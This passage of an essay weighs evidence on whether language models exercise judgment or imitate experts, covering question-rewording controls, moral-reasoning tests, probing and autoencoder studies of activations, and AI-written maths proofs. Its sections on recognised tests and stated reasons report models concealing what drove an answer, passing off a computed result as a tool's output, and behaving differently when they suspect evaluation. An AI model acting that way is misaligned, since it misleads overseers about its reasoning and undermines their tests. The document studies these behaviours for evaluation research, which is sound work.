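These figures are also evidence that GPT-5 used the pictures. A model that ignored them would give the same answer before and after the swap, so every answer that was right before would now be wrong. If it scored 83.3% on the original questions, it could score at most 16.7% on the swapped ones. GPT-5 scored three times that, so it must often have changed its answer to fit the new picture. The drop still needs explaining, and the researchers acknowledge that the new pictures may have been harder to read. Testing doctors on the same swapped questions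 would show how much harder they were.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may do better. The method will still be useful when these scores are out of date, because it turns a general doubt about shortcuts into a specific claim that can be tested and found false.

### Whether people pass the same tests

If a model fails a reworded question, a critic may say that it never understood the original. This assumes that someone who did understand would pass both versions, which researchers often don't check.

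*Humanity's First Exam*, for example, consists of 136 families of four easy questions, an original and three variants that need the same skill. A variant might rename the people in a puzzle or rearrange the objects in a picture. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly. The researchers also estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers out of 16. The five models averaged 86% on this measure.

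Most of the drop from about 97% to 86% comes from the stricter standard rather than from fragile understanding. If a model had a 97% chance of answering each question correctly, and its errors fell at random, it would get all 16 right only about 61% of the time. The models did much better than that because they repeatedly missed the same few questions. In most of the families where a leading model made any errors, they were all on the same one of the four questions.

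People were tested differently. Four people answered each original question once, and nobody answered the variants or the repeats. They got 90.8% of the originals right. If their errors had also fallen at random, they would have given 16 correct answers in a row about 21% of the time. The real figure would probably be higher, since people also tend to repeat their mistakes, but it could easily be below 86%. The selection of questions also favoured people, because the researchers kept a question only if at least three of the four people had solved it and at least one of an earlier group of models had failed it.

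The models' wrong answers are better evidence about mimicry than their overall scores. An imitator should give familiar answers to unfamiliar questions, such as the textbook solution to a well-known riddle whose crucial detail has been changed. Claude Fable 5.2, itself one of the 18 models tested, sorted all the models' wrong answers by cause and attributed about 8% to this habit or to accepting a false premise. It attributed 73% to misperceiving a picture, such as miscounting objects that partly hid each other, which is a serious weakness in a radiologist but isn't imitation. These shares are approximate, but a second model produced similar ones.

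When the researchers raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, its score for 16 correct answers rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones. A model that merely recalled an answer or reacted to a cue should have gained less from working through the steps. But extra steps might also give it more chances to retrieve the right fact, so this evidence is only suggestive.

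Studdiford and Lupyan did test people and models on the same altered versions of their everyday problems, such as the one about the soup and the stove. In one problem, Ali is south of something and turns around, and the question is whether it is still to the north. The answer is always yes, but people were right 64% of the time when the thing was far away, such as a city, and 58% when it was nearby, such as a painting. Google's Gemma 4 12B, the model whose errors most resembled people's, did worse on largely the same kinds of problem as people did.

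Inattention doesn't seem to explain this. The researchers tested a second group of 70 people and, later in the session, gave them some of the problems they had got wrong a second time. People tended to repeat their mistakes and gave reasons for them.

So failure on a reworded question can't by itself distinguish imitation from judgment, because people who presumably understand soup fail in the same way. These participants were ordinary adults, though, and the problems required no expertise. A radiologist might be much more reliable with X-rays than with compass directions. A fair test would give the altered cases to the experts whose verdicts the model had matched. If the experts still judged well and the model didn't, the critic would have good evidence of imitation.

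### Moral judgment

Moral questions combine all these difficulties. Famous dilemmas and commentary on them are widely available online, and a word like "lie" or "steal" is a strong cue to the usual verdict. There may also be no agreed answer to compare with.

Several studies have used ordinary people's opinions instead. In *A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026), 30 people and two models from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family gave yes-or-no verdicts, with reasons, on 60 scenarios, some of them moral dilemmas. (Qian works at Google DeepMind; the other two work at European universities and research institutes.) Another 153 people then judged whether a person or a machine had produced each response, and said whether they agreed with it. They identified the source correctly 64% of the time when the machine was the older model and 71% when it was the newer one; random guessing would give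 about 50%.

Participants agreed more with the human responses on questions with no moral stakes, but more with the models' responses on the most troubling dilemmas, such as whether to push someone off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley. The preference for the models' responses was statistically clear only for the newer model. Participants were also less likely to agree with a response if they believed a machine had written it, regardless of its actual source.

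This is not evidence that the models had moral judgment. The scenarios came from research published by 2004, so the models may well have been trained on both the dilemmas and reports of how people respond to them. The human answers came from ordinary participants with no particular expertise in ethics. Readers' agreement also depended partly on who they thought had written a response, so their approval is an unreliable measure of its quality.

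Comparisons with professional ethicists are rarer. The best known involve The Ethicist, the advice column that the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah writes for the *New York Times Magazine*. Scientific American's headline *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist* roughly summarises the results. The philosopher Joshua May told UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news service, that in recent studies many ordinary people preferred an AI's moral reasoning even to the column's. Their preference shows that models write persuasive advice. Other ethicists would have to read the advice without knowing its source to judge whether it was good, and even they might disagree.

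In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar judges that current systems are probably more adept at moral reasoning than the median person, and invites sceptics to give a leading model their favourite philosophical hypothetical or a dilemma of their own. A favourite hypothetical is a poor test because it is probably well known, and the model will have been trained on many answers to it. A personal dilemma is better, although the person who wrote it may have already pointed out everything that matters, leaving nothing for the model to identify.

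Lazar also reports a failure that seems to come from a surface cue. His group argues that models far too readily push users to comply with rules, even absurd or unjust ones. Breaking a rule is usually a reason for disapproval, so a model that disapproves of rule-breaking will usually agree with a thoughtful person. They disagree when the rule is bad, because a competent judge would ask whether it deserved to be followed.

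In a 2026 *Nature* paper, Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and others use the term "facsimile problem" for the underlying worry that a model may imitate moral reasoning without genuine understanding. They distinguish moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. For example, someone who returns a lost wallet only because a camera is nearby shows performance but not competence, which would require returning it because it belongs to somebody else.

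May, a co-author of the paper, described some of its proposed tests to UAB Reporter. The researchers want new cases too strange for a model to have encountered before, such as one involving artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother. They also want to repeat each case in different words and formats, because earlier research found that models gave opposite answers to the same question when asked for a brief open-ended response instead of a multiple-choice answer.

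Their most useful proposal is to vary both the features of a case that matter and those that don't. It usually matters whether a lie to a spouse conceals an affair or a surprise party, but not whether the liar tells it on Monday or Tuesday. Suppose researchers write 100 pairs of cases that differ in something relevant, and another 100 that differ only in something irrelevant. A model that changes its verdict in 90 of the relevant pairs and 5 of the irrelevant ones is responding to roughly the right things. If it changes its verdict in 90 and 85, its verdicts are unstable, and if it does so in 5 and 5, they barely depend on the details. Researchers need both numbers, since a model that always gave the same verdict would also change none of its verdicts in the irrelevant pairs.

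Passing this test would be strong evidence of competence as Haas and colleagues define it, but it might not satisfy a critic who means something more by "genuine understanding", such as what Searle thought no program could have. The test also requires people to agree on which considerations are relevant. Agreement is easy about days of the week but difficult about, say, a family's wishes in a culture where families normally make medical decisions together. The researchers acknowledge this problem and, by May's account, think it may require evaluations designed for particular cultures.

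Other researchers want to change the form of the test. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) object that most moral tests use tidy scenarios that highlight the moral features, and rarely check whether a model can recognise that it needs more information. A textbook case about a sick man's treatment may state that his brother stands to inherit. In real life, the inheritance might be mentioned once in a long email about something else, and the main difficulty would be noticing it. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) therefore recommend giving models unfiltered streams of information. They also suggest assessing whether a model's reasoning is reasonable and consistent, instead of comparing its verdicts with a supposed correct answer.

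That is sensible where thoughtful people disagree, but it makes the result depend more on who assesses the reasoning. It also rewards good explanations, and research on potemkin understanding suggests that a model can explain a concept well but fail to apply it. Paired cases avoid this problem because they test whether the model's verdict changes when the reasons change, regardless of how it explains the verdict.

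May doesn't believe that current systems have moral competence, but he thinks future ones might, and says this is why researchers need tests. His doubt is therefore a mimicry objection, not the mimicry trap.

### Recognised tests

Post-training rewards answers that people or automated graders approve of. A model that can tell a test from ordinary use might therefore give the approved answer when it suspects a test and behave differently otherwise.

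Models sometimes write that they may be being tested, as Anthropic reported of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in its 2025 system card, the document that describes the model's safety tests. Such a remark doesn't show that the possibility of a test changed the model's answers. A model could also recognise a possible test without mentioning it, since it doesn't necessarily write down everything that affects its answer.

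This explanation is unusual because it credits the model with more ability. A model can't learn which diagnosis is correct, or whether a website publishes corrections, just by noticing that it is being tested. To give the approved answer to an unfamiliar moral question, it has to work out what a thoughtful person would approve of, and that takes much of the skill the test was meant to measure. It may still lack the disposition to use that skill when nobody is checking. Lazar similarly distinguishes the ability to recognise and understand reasons from the disposition to act on them. Test recognition is therefore a poor argument that a model can't judge, but a much better argument against trusting its good behaviour during a test.

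Researchers can check whether recognising a test affects a model's verdicts by presenting the same case in two settings, once as a neat exam question and once in the middle of ordinary work, with the usual typing errors and irrelevant attachments. Random assignment to the settings matters because odd or difficult cases are more likely to arouse suspicion, so comparing the answers a model gave when it voiced suspicion with those it gave when it didn't could mislead. If the verdicts are the same in both settings, test recognition probably didn't produce them, unless the model recognised the second setting as a test too.

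A model may also tailor its answer to the person asking, even when it hasn't recognised the question as a test. May told UAB Reporter that a good evaluation should defeat models' ability to guess the answer we want to hear. Researchers can check for this by presenting the same case about a lie twice, once from someone who thinks the lie was justified and once from someone appalled by it.

Controlling for recalled answers can make it harder to control for test recognition. A case in which a father becomes his own half-brother is unlikely to be in the training text, but it is so unusual that the model is more likely to recognise it as a test. An ordinary request looks less like a test but is more likely to resemble something in the training text. No single set of cases is likely to rule out every explanation, so researchers need several sets with different weaknesses.

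| Explanation of the match | Control | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The model recalls experts' published verdicts | Cases that experts decided after training ended, with a briefing on new facts | It matches experts about as well as on older cases of equal difficulty |
| It copies the majority view | Contested questions that later evidence settled | It is often right where most experts were wrong |
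| It uses cues in the answer options | Remove the evidence but keep the options | Its score falls to chance |
| It follows a surface cue in the case | Change relevant and irrelevant features separately, and give experts the same changes | Its verdicts follow the relevant changes about as reliably as the experts' do |
| It says what the asker wants to hear | Attach opposite opinions to the same case | Its verdict stays the same |
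| It gives approved answers because it suspects a test | Present the same case as an exam question and within ordinary work, at random | Its verdicts are the same in both settings |

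## Evidence against simple imitation: internal representations and new results

All these controls change a question and observe the answer. Researchers can also look inside a language model, because the computer running it holds every number in the calculation. As the model processes a text, each layer produces a long list of numbers for each token. These numbers are called activations, and *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Anthropic, 2026) compares them to neural activity in the brain.

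To find out what the activations contain, researchers train a probe, a small separate program that predicts one particular fact from them. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it, just as a speaker's accent may reveal where she grew up without affecting her argument. Researchers therefore follow up with an intervention, in which they change the activations so that the probe's prediction changes, and check whether the network's output changes to match.

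### A network that learned Othello

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known experiment of this kind. It used Othello, a game on an 8×8 board in which a player traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own, and the trapped discs change colour. A move can recolour discs placed much earlier, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds which square.

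Li and colleagues trained a small language model on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves, each written as a list of squares such as "C4". They trained it only to predict the next move, without giving it the rules or any information about the board. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check that it hadn't simply memorized games, they trained another copy without any game that opened on C5, a quarter of all possible games. That copy's error rate was only 0.02%.

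Next they trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probe was wrong about 1.7% of squares. The same kind of probe was wrong about 25% of the time on an untrained network, so the probe can't have been working out the board by itself. Simpler probes, which only add up weighted activations, had error rates above 20%. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reported that simple probes do work if the labels are "my disc" and "my opponent's disc" instead of black and white. The network had apparently kept track of the board in terms that the first researchers hadn't tested.

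Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the probe's output showed one square changed, then let the network finish its calculation. If the network was using the board encoded in its activations, it should now predict the moves that would be legal on the altered board. They tested 1,000 positions that could occur in a game and 1,000 that no legal game could reach. The network averaged 0.12 errors per position on the reachable positions and 0.06 on the unreachable ones, compared with 2.68 and 2.59 if the intervention had had no effect. The result for the unreachable positions is more impressive because no remembered game could have supplied the answers.

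The researchers also changed squares one at a time to see which ones affected a given prediction. The squares that mattered were nearly always the ones that made the move legal. So the network was using the criterion for a legal move. If it had relied on a surface cue, it would have made wrong predictions on the impossible boards.

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) used new probing methods to extend the test to several other language models. Gilestro counts recoverable "world models" like this one among findings that make crude mimicry accounts harder to defend. He is right about any account in which learning to predict the next token can produce only a list of correlations, because here it produced a recoverable world model.

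But Othello has 64 squares and exact rules, and the network trained on 20 million games to learn one task. A chatbot may have no comparable internal representation of whether a newspaper is honest. An internal board also doesn't amount to understanding in the sense that interests philosophers. An ordinary Othello program also stores the board and uses it to find legal moves, and Searle would have said that neither program understands the game.

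### Translating activations into English

A probe can only find what someone has thought to look for. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, tried to remove this restriction for Anthropic's Claude models. A natural language autoencoder consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first writes a short text about an activation, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from that text alone. Training rewards the first copy for texts that allow a good reconstruction. The paper's autoencoders recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

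In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 completed a rhyming couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It normally ended the next line with "rabbit". The autoencoder's text for the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited that text, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They converted the old and new texts back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activations at the line break. When they scaled up this difference enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings.

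This worked only about half the time, and some of the results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Still, it is decent evidence that the model represented a rhyme before it reached the end of the line, even though it writes one token at a time.

The reliability of the texts themselves is disputed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained the autoencoder on Claude's guesses about what a model would be attending to in a passage. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, an autoencoder first trained on deliberately false guesses eventually recovered 68% of the variation, against 70% for one that started normally. Yet only 0.7% of the claims from the autoencoder started on false guesses were true, so a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true explanation. The normal version also did poorly, with its share of true claims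 falling from 21% to 7.6% during training.

One likely reason is that even the false explanations usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly, and much of the reconstruction depends on that word. The larger autoencoder for Opus 4.6 did better. About 64% of its claims about general themes held up, but only 24% of its claims about details did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge the problem and advise readers to look for recurring themes and check them by other means.

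Interventions provide one such check, because they test a predicted change in behaviour. But the couplet experiment has a weakness, since adding the idea of a mouse to a model might make it write "mouse" whether or not it had been planning to write "rabbit". The researchers recognised this, and in another experiment they made an edit that didn't name the answer they hoped for.

### Stated reasons and actual causes

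In that experiment, the researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, after adding a formula to its instructions that implied a reward for even ones. Adding the formula changed the model's answers from always odd to almost always even, and the model never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the autoencoder's text and added the resulting difference to the activations. This made the model give odd numbers more often, and it had a larger effect than a random change.

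The researchers could remove the formula and compare the answers, so we can see that it affected the answer without trusting the autoencoder. But small changes to the prompt altered the effect, and it did not appear in the public version of the model. The result therefore shows that a model can leave the cause of its answer unmentioned, but not how often models do so.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave the model a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy, which misleadingly implied that the answer came from the tool. The autoencoder's texts suggested that the model had computed the answer before it called the tool. A different method, which traces how much each internal feature contributes to an output, supported this.

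Similarly, a model may suspect that it is being tested without saying so. On 10 of 16 evaluations, the autoencoder's texts suggested such suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts, and on seven of those ten the model never voiced any. In ordinary coding sessions, the texts suggested suspicion in 4% of transcripts. When the researchers rewrote test questions to look more like real requests, the signs of suspicion generally declined or stayed the same. These percentages are rough because the researchers read the activations at only 50 tokens per transcript. On one evaluation, they detected less suspicion in the activations than the model had openly expressed.

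The medical test by Gu and colleagues supports the same conclusion without measuring the models' internals. Some models justified their answers with features of pictures they had never received, so the answers came from something other than the pictures.

This is a problem for anyone who infers how a model judges from what it writes about its judgments. Loru and colleagues took the models' keywords as evidence of word association, and Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite the same study for the claim that models rely on "systematically different evaluative criteria". If the stated criteria don't reliably match the causes, neither inference is safe. The same goes for people on the other side of the dispute. A model that justifies its rating with a fine paragraph about corrections policies and ownership may have followed the outlet's name. (People's explanations of their own judgments can be unreliable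 too.)

A model's explanation is still useful as a hypothesis. If the explanation for a website's low rating is that the site lists no owner, researchers can add an owner's name and see whether the rating changes.

### The unit distance problem

Another way to rule out copying is to give a model a problem that no expert has solved. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about 2*n*.

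A grid can do better if the unit is longer than the distance between neighbours. The number 65 is the sum of two squares in two ways, 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², so a point well inside a large grid has 16 others at a distance of √65. If we shrink the grid until √65 becomes 1, we get about 8*n* pairs. Larger numbers with more such sums give more pairs, but they need larger grids, and the number of pairs per point grows very slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, with the number of pairs growing no faster than *n* raised to a power that approaches 1 as *n* grows.

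In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved this. For infinitely many values of *n*, some arrangements have at least *n*^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin soon showed that δ can be 0.014. According to *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026), the OpenAI researcher Lijie Chen ran the model and two colleagues verified the proof. OpenAI says the model is a general-purpose one that it had been testing on a collection of Erdős's problems.

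In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), nine mathematicians explained and simplified the model's proof. The points of Erdős's grid correspond to numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *i* is the square root of −1. Erdős used more and more primes in this one number system to get more pairs. The model's proof keeps the set of primes fixed and uses an infinite sequence of increasingly complicated number systems. Each system gives a collection of steps exactly one unit long, and two points in a suitable set form a pair whenever one of these steps leads from one to the other. Many steps may lead out of the set, but the number of steps grows fast enough from one system to the next to outweigh this loss.

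The answer was new and contradicted expert opinion. Most specialists believed the conjecture, so a system that reproduced their views would have tried to prove it and could not have succeeded. Arul Shankar, one of the nine, reports that most of the model's written reasoning went into looking for a counterexample.

Sawin explains that people had missed it because the natural first step, replacing Erdős's number system with one other, gives exactly the bound Erdős already had, so nothing suggests that the choice of system matters. The bound improves only with a whole sequence of systems. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, had once looked for a counterexample himself without success. He had thought of using increasingly complicated systems, but found the idea "very scary" because such attempts often fail after a great deal of work.

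A successful proof is little evidence of how often the model fails. Melanie Matchett Wood points out that the result leaves out all the times AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. Those failures are a good reason to check the next proof, but not to think this one was a lucky accident, because an argument in which every step has to fit the others won't come together by chance.

### VP ≠ VNP

In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each published a computer-checked proof, written by a model, of a conjecture that Leslie Valiant made in 1979. The conjecture concerns two formulas for a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. The permanent adds up the products from every possible way of picking one number from each row without using any column twice. For a table with rows (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*), this gives *ad* + *bc*. The determinant subtracts some of these products instead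 of adding them, so here it is *ad* − *bc*.

A table with 20 rows has about 2.4 billion billion such products. A shortcut gives the determinant in a few thousand steps, but *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (Naru News, 2026) explains that even the best known method for the permanent takes a number of steps that keeps doubling as the table grows. Valiant conjectured that computing the permanent with additions and multiplications takes a number of operations that grows faster than any fixed power of the number of rows. This conjecture is the algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in computer science, but it does not settle that problem.

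*Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) describes Anthropic's proof, a 70-page paper by an internal research version of Claude, with about 73,000 lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. Anthropic's researchers helped improve the presentation. *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that OpenAI's proof followed Anthropic's by three hours and 47 minutes and took a different route. The same article reports that for more than forty years, nobody had proved that the permanent of a table with *m* rows needs more than about *m*² log *m* operations.

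### When the experts were wrong

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tests models on more ordinary expert work than proving new theorems. It contains 50 unpublished calculations from theoretical physicists, each of which would typically take a leading specialist about a day or less. The answers were numbers that nobody could guess, and the researchers knew of no public source for any of them.

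OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right when it could search the web and 46 when it couldn't, at an average cost of under three dollars. At first it seemed to have made several more mistakes. When the physicists looked again, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and in every one of these cases the corrected solution matched Astra's answer. Copying the experts' answers would have meant copying their errors, so these few cases are better evidence against imitation than all the problems on which the model and the experts agreed from the start. (The researchers mainly had reason to recheck disagreements. If Astra and an expert ever made the same mistake, it would have counted as a correct answer.)

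The test also showed some models imitating. One problem concerned a four-dimensional spacetime, and a published paper had solved a similar problem in five dimensions. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 found the paper and used its formulas without adapting them to four dimensions, while Astra got the right answer.

Chandra and colleagues call these "turn-the-crank" problems, in which a researcher extends an existing result by known methods. Because web access had only a small effect, they conclude that the models have memorised much of the physics literature. They also can't rule out leaks, because some of the physicists used AI to help solve their own problems. But a leaked wrong answer wouldn't have helped Astra find the right one.

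### Whether the models only recombine old techniques

In early 2026, before most of these results, Quattrociocchi and colleagues dismissed AI proofs of several lesser Erdős problems. They cited the mathematician Terence Tao for the view that such proofs mainly reflect a model's ability to search, recombine and iterate over existing techniques. They added that some Erdős problems had stayed open because they were obscure.

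Obscurity can't explain the unit distance result. Thomas Bloom had listed the problem among the top ten Erdős problems a month before the model solved it, and Noga Alon told OpenAI that he thought every mathematician in the field had worked on it.

The charge of recombination is stronger. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that the tools in the proof were not new, although their use in this area appears to be. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, said the model had not invented "something fundamentally new". Wood believes the right experts would have found the counterexample if someone had brought them together and asked them to look for one.

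The mathematician Timothy Gowers suggests making the question more precise by measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. For the unit distance problem, the hints might be to look for a counterexample, to generalise Erdős's grid, and to try a sequence of number systems while keeping the primes small. An expert might need a few more, but Gowers guesses that the series would be fairly short. He thinks that a celebrated 2015 proof by Larry Guth and Nets Katz about a related problem would have needed a much longer one. He calls this wild speculation, but it gives the recombination reply a testable implication, that models will fail at proofs that need a long series of hints.

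Even if the hints were short, the model had to work without them. The literature contains a huge number of techniques, and nearly all combinations of them lead nowhere. The model had to choose one that most experts would have considered a waste of time, and then make the details work. Shankar thinks the proof shows that models can have "original ingenious ideas", while Bubeck says nothing fundamentally new went into it. Both could be right, because a new combination of known techniques can be ingenious. But the objection has now changed from the claim that models reproduce what experts have already concluded to the claim that they reach new conclusions with old tools, as most mathematicians do.

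The later results weaken the reply further. Gowers was relieved to learn that the unit distance result was a counterexample, because he could imagine a computer finding one by trying many things until it got lucky. That approach can't prove VP ≠ VNP, because the proof has to rule out every possible sequence of additions and multiplications, and no number of examples would do that. In May Gowers bet that AI would soon solve many problems that mathematicians couldn't easily dismiss as easier than expected, and VP ≠ VNP looks like one of them. Chandra and colleagues mention others, including the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and had a million-dollar prize.

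This evidence doesn't prove that the new proofs contain new ideas. A correct proof may consist entirely of known techniques, and it can take specialists a long time to find out whether it does. Yuen read a different OpenAI proof, about quantum information, and wrote in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that he had "no idea" whether some broader theory would have made its steps obvious. Anyone who says that the VP ≠ VNP proofs merely recombine old techniques now has to identify those techniques. If recombining old techniques can settle questions like these, being restricted to it is no longer much of a limitation.

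### Verdicts that nobody can check like a proof

These results don't show that models are good judges of newspapers, because they come from fields where correctness doesn't depend on an expert's opinion. Mathematicians checked the unit distance proof step by step, and Lean did the same for the VP ≠ VNP proofs. People still have to confirm that the theorem written in Lean is the one Valiant had in mind, but they can do this by reading some definitions instead of all 73,000 lines of code. In physics, experts who disagree with a model can redo the calculation, which is how Chandra and colleagues discovered that the experts had been wrong.

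When a model distrusts an outlet that NewsGuard trusts, there is no calculation to redo to see which is right, so the study by Loru and colleagues could not detect anything NewsGuard had missed. Medicine is somewhere in between, since a biopsy or the course of an illness may settle a diagnosis later, while ethical questions may never have an agreed answer.

The difference also affects how models learn. Developers can reward a model for a proof that passes a check, but for moral advice they mostly have to reward answers that people or automated graders rate highly. A model could therefore learn to reason carefully in mathematics but learn only to give the expected sort of answer in ethics. OpenAI argues that being able to keep a long argument coherent should help in fields such as medicine. That seems likely, but a doctor also has to decide which facts matter before constructing an argument.

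Chandra and colleagues noticed a similar gap within physics. In their experience, models that calculate almost perfectly still have poor taste in problems. When asked to suggest new problems, the models dwell on details that a physicist would find uninteresting, and when a problem proves too hard, they are bad at switching to a simpler one that is equally worth solving. The researchers say they can't quantify these impressions and that other physicists may have had different experiences.

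## Whether the argument applies equally to human experts

Where nobody can check a verdict like a proof, a critic who doubts a model's judgment usually asks how the model reached it. But we can seldom see how a radiologist or an editor reached a verdict either. Defenders of AI turn this into the parity reply, which holds that the mimicry objection, applied consistently, would deny judgment to human experts too. In steps, it derives something absurd from the critic's standard:

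1. Correct verdicts and plausible explanations aren't good evidence of judgment unless we have verified the process behind them.
2. Correct verdicts and plausible explanations are all the evidence we have that human experts judge, and we haven't verified the process.
3. So we have no good evidence that human experts judge.
4. But we do have good evidence that many of them judge.
5. So the standard in step 1 is too strict.

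Few critics would deny step 4, but they can deny step 2 by arguing that we know more about people than their verdicts and explanations, or they can narrow step 1 to cover only systems built to imitate. The strength of these replies depends partly on what experts are actually like.

### Turing's answer to the argument from consciousness

The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) gave the best-known version of the reply in the paper that proposed the Turing test. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt" and knew that it had written it. Turing pointed out that, on the most extreme form of this view, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine, and the only way to be sure that another person thinks is to be that person. Rather than argue about this endlessly, he wrote, people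 usually adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He expected most supporters of Jefferson's argument to give it up rather than doubt that other people think.

Turing wanted machines to face something like an oral exam rather than receive the same courtesy. Examiners use such exams to find out whether a student understands a subject or has "learnt it parrot fashion". In his example, an examiner asks the writer of a sonnet that begins "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day" why a spring day wouldn't do. The writer answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests a winter's day, which would scan, and the writer objects that nobody would like the comparison. When the examiner says that Christmas is a winter's day and that Dickens's Mr Pickwick might not mind being compared to it, the writer replies that the phrase means a typical winter's day. Jefferson had called it "an easy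 contrivance" to make a machine signal feelings artificially, but Turing doubted that Jefferson would say so of a machine that kept up answers like these.

Turing's polite convention may oblige us to assume that a student thinks, but not that she understands sonnets. Universities hold exams because some students don't. People therefore already face something like the demand that critics make of models when a particular skill is in question. An examiner testing a language model would need a different poem from the one in Turing's questions, because the model was almost certainly trained on that sonnet, a great deal of commentary on it, and Turing's paper.

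Li (2025), in *Perfect AI Mimicry and the Epistemology of Consciousness*, revives the argument and applies it to a machine that nobody could tell from a human by observing it or interacting with it. Li argues that such a machine would challenge the consistency of how we attribute consciousness, because we attribute it to one another "heavily, if not exclusively" on the evidence of behaviour and interaction. But "heavily" leaves room for other evidence. If we also rely on knowing that other people have brains like ours, then the perfect mimic lacks part of our evidence that other people are conscious.

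### Clinicians and formulas

Psychologists have long studied experts by comparing them with formulas. Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* reviewed studies that compared trained people's intuition with a weighted sum of numbers. A formula might combine applicants' test scores, grades and letters of recommendation to predict how professors would later rate them as graduate students. Robyn Dawes's *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* recounts that the formulas did better. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes a 1996 preface in which Meehl reports that clinicians did better in no more than 5% of 136 studies.

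The clinicians may still have been exercising judgment even though a formula outperformed them. But the result makes it harder to assume that whatever experts do beyond adding up the evidence improves their verdicts.

Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, explains why a weighted sum that closely matches an expert's judgments doesn't show that the expert is only adding up numbers. He had people judge strangers' intelligence or sociability from profiles of scores, then calculated the weighted sum of the scores that came closest to each judge's ratings. Judge 15 rated the intelligence of 100 people from nine pieces of information and rated them again several days later. The weighted sum correlated with the judge's ratings at 0.948, higher than the 0.876 correlation between the judge's own two sets of ratings.

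But Hoffman warned that even perfect prediction wouldn't reveal the mental process. If a judge's ratings always equal X + Y, they also always equal √(X² + Y² + 2XY), provided the sum isn't negative, and we can't tell from the ratings which calculation the judge did, if either. He called such formulas "paramorphic", a term from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite have the same chemical composition but different crystal structures. Similarly, a formula can predict a judge's ratings correctly without showing how the judge reached them. Defenders of AI who say that experts are just pattern-matchers too therefore need more evidence than a formula that fits the experts' ratings.

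In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) tested whether such formulas could replace the people they imitated. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had looked at 861 psychiatric patients' scores on the MMPI, a personality questionnaire, and rated how psychotic, as opposed to neurotic, each patient seemed. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of the 11 MMPI scores to that psychologist's ratings. He did not use the patients' diagnoses to do this, so each formula only imitated one psychologist. He then compared the formulas' results and the psychologists' ratings with the diagnoses.

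Goldberg found that 86% of the formulas were more accurate than the psychologists they imitated. The margins were small. The typical psychologist's ratings correlated with the diagnoses at 0.28, and the typical formula's at 0.31. But when Goldberg built the formulas from only a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, 72% of the formulas were still more accurate than the psychologists.

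Goldberg's explanation is that people get tired, bored and distracted, and so apply their own policies unevenly. The mathematics shows how this can outweigh whatever insight a formula leaves out:

psychologist's accuracy = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

Rₑ measures how closely the best possible weighted sum tracks the diagnoses. Rₛ measures how closely a psychologist's formula, also a weighted sum, tracks that psychologist's own ratings. G is the correlation between the two sums. C is the correlation between the parts of the diagnoses and ratings that the sums leave unexplained, so it is positive if the psychologist picked up something useful that no weighted sum would capture.

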